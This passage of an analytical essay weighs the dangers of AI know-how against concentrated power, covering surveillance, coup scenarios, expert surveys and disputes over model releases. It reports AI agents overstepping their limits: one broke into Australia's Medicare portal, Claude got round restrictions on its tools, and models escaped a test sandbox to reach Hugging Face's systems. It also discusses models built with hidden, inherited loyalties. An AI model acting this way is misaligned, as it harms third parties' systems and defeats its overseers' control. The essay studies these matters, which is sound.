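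Newer models have attracted similar interest. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning an account apparently connected to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system to warn police about travel by Uyghurs classified as high-risk. The request is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that the system was built.

Elected governments use AI against people who cannot vote them out. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers told the magazine that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that analysts used alongside other sources. If the officers' account is right,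 the army already had the weapons and authority, and AI saved it the time that careful checking would have taken.

### AI agents

In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for instance by browsing the web and running programs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government gave to parliament.

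OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information.

The agent needed internet access to reach the portal and skill to break into it. OpenAI had connected it to the internet and left off the usual safeguards of its public models, but nobody had given it a password or permission to enter. Most human researchers who knew how to break in would still have stopped when they found that the file was private, but the agent lacked that judgement, or at least did not act on it.

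Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal and considered the behaviour much less serious than four earlier incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems.

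Those four incidents depended more on a mistake about access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was taking tests of its hacking ability without the safeguards that released models have. The testers told it that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had set up its network access wrongly, and the systems it attacked were real. Claude already had the skill the tests were meant to measure. A correct setup would have prevented the harm without making the model less skilled.

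Cutting off a model's access works only if the model cannot regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). The models gained this access through their skill. As models become more skilled, a developer's restrictions on their access will offer less protection unless the barriers improve too.

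OpenAI's delay in telling Australia is an example of private information. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tips from the public. For four weeks after OpenAI documented the breach, the agency did not know that its portal had a weakness somebody else could have exploited. OpenAI was also late to look, and found the breach only in a later review of billions of runs.

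### Comparing the severity

No known case involving criminals or agents comes close to being a large harm. The theft of 67,000 people's data is serious, but far less so than thousands of deaths. Computer attacks can kill without AI. A London hospital trust concluded in 2025 that a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

Mass detention in Xinjiang is a large harm. Outside observers estimate that about a million people were detained, and in 2022 the UN human rights office said that China's treatment of them might amount to crimes against humanity. Most of that harm might have happened without the software. But even if the software accounted for only 1 per cent of a million detentions, it would have helped to imprison 10,000 people, which is worse than anything criminals are known to have done with AI.

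The agents did the least damage, partly by luck. The Medicare portal held no sensitive patient information, but there is no sign that the agent chose it for that reason. A similar lapse on a hospital's network could be much more serious. The current ranking therefore reflects who has had power over people so far more than what a capable agent could do.

### Reporting bias

The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study all belonged to its own users, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activities they knew in enough detail. The FBI found that attackers using the free tool mostly chose Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. Anthropic would have no record of those attacks, so its study probably misses many of the criminals the NCSC describes.

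What a company discloses also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic began reviewing its tests after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A developer that had never looked would have nothing to disclose and might appear safer than Anthropic.

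Governments rarely report on themselves. The NCSC and the FBI warn about criminals and foreign states but don't list their own governments' operations. Much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaked files, former detainees and an app that Human Rights Watch obtained. American companies may also find it easier to accuse a Chinese agency of misuse than an American agency that buys their products.

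Uneven detection can distort a count of published cases. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 criminals and 100 government teams misuse AI. Companies catch half the criminals but only 5 per cent of the government teams, because most of the teams run their own models. The published cases would then include 500 criminals and five government teams, a ratio of 100 to one, when the real ratio is ten to one.

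## What researchers argue and forecast about advanced AI

By late 2026, most known misuse of AI had either saved people labour or supplied a skill they lacked. Arguments about more advanced systems concern much larger versions of these two effects. If AI could do almost all the work of soldiers, officials and scientists, a ruler would need fewer followers and an attacker would need less training. Researchers disagree about which change is more dangerous and whether either will happen soon.

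### Coups without followers

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence, so that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy.

One route to disproportionate power is a workforce that obeys only its leader. For example, a government under pressure from a rival might replace its soldiers with robots. If the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, the robots may obey an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

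Another route is through AI with hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company who had replaced his engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to the next, until a model loyal to him was running military systems. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only as demonstrations.

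A few people could also keep the best systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that by 2030 one AI project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if the software were as efficient as the brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

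An example with invented numbers shows how needing fewer accomplices makes a plot easier to hide. If a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. With ten people it is about 82 per cent. Plotters who could give the other 90 jobs to AI would be about six times as likely to keep their secret.

People's reluctance to use violence for their rulers has done little to prevent mass killing, since the Khmer Rouge and the Rwandan government found enough willing killers. But it has helped to end regimes. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu, and he fled the same day. Robot soldiers might therefore affect how long a tyrant can stay in power more than how many people he can kill.

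*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that a would-be tyrant who automates the state makes it more capable but comes to depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A president who replaced his generals with software would have to trust its makers instead. The easier it is to hide a loyalty in an AI system, the more a ruler risks by giving it control of an army. He might still take the risk if he expected a rival country to automate first.

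The coup argument also depends on large assumptions. Forethought acknowledges that every route requires AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and that the first two require governments and armies to adopt it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* also cites research showing that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups. That finding only partly weakens the argument, since AI that helped with surveillance and propaganda would help those leaders too.

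Researchers disagree about who is most likely to compromise AI models. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plant secret loyalties, while *AI Integrity* (2026) describes states as the most likely to tamper with models. In the forum post *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson says the risk of a coup is about as important as the risk of AI itself taking over, but much more neglected.

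### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that, unlike in a coup, people could lose control of their societies without anyone taking it from them.

They argue that economies and governments serve people even moderately well largely because these systems cannot run without people. Voting, striking and boycotting companies also give people influence, but less. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of national output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Firms need workers, and the wages they pay let people buy what they want, which gives firms a reason to make it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to keep citizens reasonably content.

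If AI became cheaper and better than people at nearly every job, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. A company can copy a trained AI system but not a trained surgeon, and it doesn't have to pay the system a minimum wage. People who saw this coming would have less reason to spend years learning a profession, which would speed up the change. As wages shrank, people would lose influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less need to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could lobby against attempts to protect human jobs.

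People might not notice that they were losing influence, because they could be getting richer at the same time. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. If output grew to 1,000 units and people's share fell to 10 per cent, they would receive 100 units. They would be two-thirds richer, but nine-tenths of the output would not go to people. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

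The scenario doesn't fit either account well, because nobody starts with disproportionate power, and neither dangerous know-how nor secrecy plays much part. It is closer to Bostrom's example of climate change, in which billions of people each do a little damage because it benefits them. But it does support the power account's point about checks. Rummel's data suggested that a lack of checks does more harm than the amount of power, and in this scenario the checks weaken by themselves.

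Critics mostly question the later steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Millions of people who had lost their jobs could presumably still vote for a time, and could vote to tax the technology or slow it down. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating decisions to machines does not by itself make the loss of power permanent. People may keep the right to overrule the machines, the means to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement.

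Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those institutions before people can use them. Oil provides a partial test. Many governments that live on oil revenue hold no free elections, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. However, Norway's government still depended on its citizens, who kept their jobs and went on paying taxes.

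### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more capable AI has to become more powerful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they divide the usual worry about losing control into two steps, in which AI systems become more capable and then gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect power to follow capability, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, for instance by restricting their access and monitoring what they do.

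They think there will be time to do this because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is likely to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and the robot stole them, the company would switch it off long before trusting it with anything important.

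The economy has so far behaved much as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they note that he agrees. At the time, growth had been average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent.

Two of their more specific predictions look less secure. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events. Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on a contest between ten professionals and the ten best AI forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction had not clearly failed by late 2026.

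Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in advance that small gifts to charity are a poor test because people often give willingly, so the result weakens their prediction but does not disprove it.

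AI agents' reliability is improving quickly but unevenly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code that serves models to users. In a July review of the evidence, Wiblin (2026) listed the gap between clean tests and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

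*AI is not normal technology* accepts much of what proponents of the "normal technology" view say about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that they still understate how far AI could change human life. Their later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that "normal" was never meant to play down the task of adapting, and that institutions will have to react to effects nobody can foresee.

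Thompson objects that AI, unlike earlier technologies, acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers do not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about crime, as the rise in AI-driven hacking in autumn 2026 suggests. They also left military AI out of their original analysis, so it does not address the fear of a coup by robot soldiers.

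Capable systems can sometimes gain access by themselves, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. This makes restricting access harder than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but it does not refute their argument, because they want several layers of defence.

"AI as Normal Technology" is optimistic about AI, but its view is closer to the power account than that suggests. It argues that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophes other researchers fear, because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests.

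### Dangerous even when it obeys

Nielsen also doubts that alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, can be the main defence, but for a different reason. He thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even if it always obeyed, because it would give destructive power to whoever controlled it. People who find a machine rebellion implausible may therefore dismiss the danger too soon.

One problem is that people want AI to do different things. National militaries are unlikely to accept a system that withholds dangerous knowledge, and other users may remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues, who retrained a freely available model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful with pandemic agents. He also argues that an unrestricted system is easier to build than a safe one, because truth is a clear target, while people have to keep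 renegotiating what a safe system should refuse to do.

Alignment may even bring the danger closer by making AI easier to sell. Nielsen's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. In terms of the earlier formula, N × p × D, alignment reduces the chance that the AI itself will cause a disaster, but it does less to change users' intentions and may increase the number of users.

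In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript criticising his own essay. Some readers thought he wanted uncontrolled superintelligence. He replied that alignment is only a means to safety, as strong arms are a means to swimming well. He said a swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but lifting weights alone is not enough to reach the Olympics.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its goals will decide almost everything, so alignment becomes the main task. Nielsen still considers alignment a subsidiary goal that companies will pay for anyway. He thinks work on it has probably made a single dominant system less likely while speeding up progress towards one, and he calls the issue "genuinely very complicated".

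Nielsen also considers a historical objection. People in 5000 BCE, asked to imagine a world in which everyone had a thousand times as much destructive power, would have expected ruin. Instead, their descendants developed the rule of law and the separation of powers. Nielsen agrees that better government helped a lot, but thinks it foolish to assume that government will improve fast enough this time.

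Nielsen had described superintelligence as a cheap route to catastrophe, but he concedes in the postscript that he expects the first one to be extremely expensive. While the expense remains that high, only states and very large companies could own one, so by his own argument the early danger would come from powerful actors. Knowledge would become the greater worry later, if superintelligence became cheap.

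### Why Amodei worries more about states

Amodei fears that AI will give disturbed individuals the abilities of experts, but he says he is likely substantially more worried about people using AI to seize or keep power. He reasons, much as Forethought does, that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. He fears autonomous weapons, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with a government, and personal AI agents that shape their users' opinions over years. He also imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI that advises a ruler on strategy as well as the Prussian statesman could have.

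Amodei ranks four kinds of actor by how much AI they can use, how much political power they start with and whether they have a history of repression.

| Actor, most worrying first | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | It has advanced AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state | China trails in producing advanced chips |
| Democracies that lead in AI | AI tools need so few operators that leaders could get round the usual safeguards | Laws and norms, which are eroding in some countries |
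| Other undemocratic countries with large data centres | Their governments could seize the data centres and the AI running in them | Most cannot develop leading models |
| AI companies | They have the greatest expertise and can influence millions of users | They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

Amodei, who runs an AI company that supplies American defence and intelligence agencies, admits that ranking AI companies is awkward for him. He ranks them last, which is convenient for his company. Forethought counts the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. The rankings may differ partly because they concern different dangers. A company would struggle to repress a population without a state's police and courts, but it would be well placed to hide a loyalty in the software that a state buys.

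Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror who had better AI. AI might learn to find nuclear-armed submarines, or the conqueror might use surveillance and propaganda to take control of a country without any clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. Defenders could use AI too, but he thinks it would have to be comparably powerful. He fears that the leading country could use its AI to build the next generation and pull further ahead. Even if several powers kept equally capable AI, each could still repress its own people, who would have no such AI to defend themselves.

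His fear of slow, personal propaganda has less support so far. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that covertly argued against its users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 people, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. For now, a ruler would seem to gain more from arguing openly than from hidden influence, though hidden influence might work better for a government that also controlled the news, and future systems may be more persuasive.

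### When one owner holds the expertise

Researchers disagree partly because AI can turn knowledge into power. Until recently, most expertise was in people's heads. A government that wanted an atomic bomb had to recruit physicists, who could argue, resign or leak the plans. Advanced AI would put much of that expertise in a machine, and the machine's owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed. Money could then raise K almost directly in the formula harm = min(P, K), so a rich actor would seldom lack know-how for long.

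An owner can also share the expertise. If a company sells access to its model or lets anyone download it, know-how spreads to many people, which is Nielsen's worry. If the company keeps its best model to itself, know-how gathers in a few hands, which is Forethought's. The balance depends on how far public models lag behind private ones and how fast AI improves. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and the public gets each model m months after its owner. Then

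owner's advantage = 2^(m/d)

Kapoor and Narayanan say the leading models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If the lag were three months and AI capability doubled every six months, an invented rate, the leading model would be about 1.4 times as capable as the best public one. If AI began to improve itself and capability doubled every month, the same lag would make the leading model eight times as capable. A short lag is therefore weak protection against concentrated power if progress speeds up. It also does little to keep dangerous knowledge from the public, because each new ability spreads within months.

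A few companies already supply most of this expertise to businesses. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. That gives the three firms influence over their customers, and a fault in one model could affect thousands of organisations at once.

Governments have noticed that a supplier of expertise has power over its buyer. Anthropic asked the American government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), explains that the majority accepted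 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The case supports the point that automation makes rulers dependent on suppliers, but it also shows a state using its legal power against a supplier.

### What experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of the experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk.

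For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to rights or democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In a separate question, all the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

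| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) | With mitigations | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |

The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a slightly higher chance than power centralization, which is only weak support for the knowledge account. The confidence intervals overlap for most of their length, and the experts expected mitigations to reduce both chances by roughly two-fifths. The shares of experts who named each as a top concern differ by 3.3 percentage points, or nine people at most.

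The survey's categories do not match the two accounts, so a larger survey with the same questions would not settle the matter. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both national programmes for autonomous weapons and lone attackers with ordinary AI tools. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and accidents. "Power centralization" includes the unfair distribution of wealth as well as political control. An expert who feared an army using AI weapons against its own citizens could reasonably have counted that under any of the three.

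The scale of harm causes a similar problem. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion but killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, as would permanent authoritarian rule over the world, so one expert might have been thinking of deaths and another of money. The experts also explained why the two dangers are connected. One said power centralization is stubborn because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

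The percentages may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, who may worry more than other experts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of about 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament estimates for a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent, but the tournament required 800 million deaths for a catastrophe, while the panel's threshold was a million.

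An older survey separates the two accounts a little better. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Asked about the next thirty years, 73 per cent thought that dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same proportion thought so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Respondents rated how much concern each danger deserved, not how likely or deadly it was, so the equal figures do not mean that they expected equal harm.

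The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to isolating the effect of know-how in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and far more if the epidemic killed millions. Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

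## What each account implies for AI oversight

A government that accepts the knowledge account will mainly want to watch the people who use AI systems, while one that accepts the power account will mainly want to watch whoever controls those systems, which may include the government itself.

| Danger | Measure | How it works | Who must be watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Model safeguards | The model refuses dangerous requests | Users |
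| Know-how | Tiered access | Vetted users get abilities that the public does not | Users, and whoever vets them |
| Know-how | Security of model weights | Guards and software stop people from copying the model | Staff, hackers and spies |
| Know-how | DNA synthesis screening | Suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying | Suppliers and customers |
| Private information | Disclosure | Companies publish test results and report accidents | Companies |
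| Private information | Audits | Outsiders check the companies' statements | Companies and auditors |
| Private information | Whistleblower protection | Staff can report a danger without losing their jobs | Managers |
| Private information | Liability | Companies pay for the harm they cause | Companies |
| Unchecked power | Limits on government use | Laws or contracts forbid uses such as mass surveillance | Armies, police and spy agencies |
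| Unchecked power | Several independent suppliers | No single company controls the AI that others rely on | Dominant companies |
| Unchecked power | Shared access | Courts, legislatures and researchers get equally good AI | Whoever hands out access |
| Unchecked power | Outside checks on AI companies | Inspectors look for abuses by a company's own leaders | Executives |

Safeguards usually combine training, which teaches a model to refuse, with separate programs that block dangerous answers. Both depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights, including a thief, can run the model without the blocking programs and retrain it to stop refusing, as Esvelt and his colleagues did cheaply with a downloadable model.

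DNA screening works at a later stage. It can stop an attacker whether they learned from a chatbot, a library or a stolen model, but only if nearly every supplier takes part. If each supplier independently refused 90 per cent of dangerous orders, someone who tried ten suppliers would have a 65 per cent chance of finding one that filled the order. Suppliers could lower that chance considerably by telling one another about refusals.

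The remedies for private information differ in whom the public has to trust. A company that publishes its own safety tests decides which tests to run. An outside auditor can run others, though an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Whistleblower protection works without an inspector. If a hundred employees know about a hidden danger, doubling each one's chance of reporting it from 1 to 2 per cent raises the chance that someone will from 63 to 87 per cent. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers themselves, and in the laboratory market for repairs it did far more than the other safeguards.

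Measures against unchecked power must work on people who have the power to resist them. A legal limit on surveillance achieves little if judges and legislators cannot find out what an agency is doing. This is one reason to give them AI as capable as the agency's. Inspecting an AI company is also harder than testing its product, but a model with the kind of hidden loyalty Forethought fears could behave normally in every test, so inspectors would need to see how the company trained it.

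*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a check that relies less on regulators. Journalists, researchers and artists would bargain collectively over the use of their work in AI, and could demand both payment and limits on what companies do with the resulting systems. They would have this influence only while developers needed new material from people.

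Monitoring AI users can reduce one danger while adding to another. To catch the rare user who wants to build a weapon, a company has to keep and search records of what everybody asks. A government could use the same records to find out which journalists were investigating it and which of its opponents were planning a protest. Deleting the records would protect the journalists and opponents, but it would also protect the attacker.

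### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations for defensive work in a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

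The case for the restriction depends on the knowledge account. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was necessary because similar abilities would soon be widespread and the industry needed time to prepare. In terms of N × p × D × (1 − b), Anthropic was delaying the rise in N, the number of capable attackers, until defenders could raise b.

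Sceptics suspected that the restriction on Mythos Preview was marketing. InfoQ (2026) reports that some online commenters recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI at first withheld over safety concerns and which now looks weak. The flaws that Mythos Preview had already found suggest that the restriction was more than publicity. But it could provide only a little time if, as Willison expected, similar abilities soon appeared elsewhere.

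Someone who holds the power account would object that one private company decided who could use the model and who had to wait. Most of the named partners were large American firms. A hospital in Kenya or a small software company had no say, although it would benefit whenever Apple or Microsoft repaired a flaw and sent out an update. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, also describes programs that monitored the partners' use of the model for signs of misuse but did not block anything. That relies on every partner's staff being trustworthy, but if the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, a trusted insider sent them.

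Anthropic has since applied the same idea to its commercial models. It describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable, which anyone can use, refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. Mythos answers more of them, but only for vetted organisations. The public now has the same model as those organisations, but Anthropic decides who can use all of it.

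### The American government's hold over releases

A government could make these decisions instead. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The review would last up to 30 days and focus on hacking and other threats to national security (HSF Kramer, 2026). The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

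On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from everyone until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made "voluntary" meaningless for every other developer.

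The government argues that a model with strong hacking abilities can endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and that the developer profits from releasing it early. Officials also answer to voters, unlike Anthropic's executives. A Just Security article praises the order for creating a government benchmark to measure when a model's hacking abilities cross a dangerous threshold, and says the review should be compulsory. Even the Center for American Progress, which distrusts this administration, accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done something similar.

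Critics object to how the government used its power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June decision was arbitrary, because it apparently came after Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards, with no formal test or agreed threshold. Given the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to a danger or punishing the company. A second article at Just Security says that compulsory licensing would need a statutory basis, which the order does not provide. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a commercial objection, warning that holding back American models could help Chinese competitors.

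The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) notes that outsiders still didn't know in October which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which points out that officials could secretly give one party's national committee an advanced model before an election and deny it to the other. He offers no evidence that they have, but a secret framework would make such favouritism hard to discover.

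Secrecy about how models are reviewed is harder to justify than the review itself. Publishing details of a newly found flaw could help an attacker, but publishing the rules for who reviews a model, how long they may take and how a company can appeal would not. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. That would let a president act quickly against dangerous know-how while allowing the courts, and perhaps Congress, to stop misuse of the power.

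### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms forbade them to use it for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused, and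 Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a risk under two separate laws.

The government's supporters appeal to accountability. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove the officials who direct a war, but not a supplier's executives. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down and cause an important operation to fail.

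Anthropic said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. A limit of "all lawful uses" is weak if the law is out of date. The ACLU (2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology told the appeals court that existing law does not adequately protect Americans when agencies apply AI to the huge amounts of personal data they already hold.

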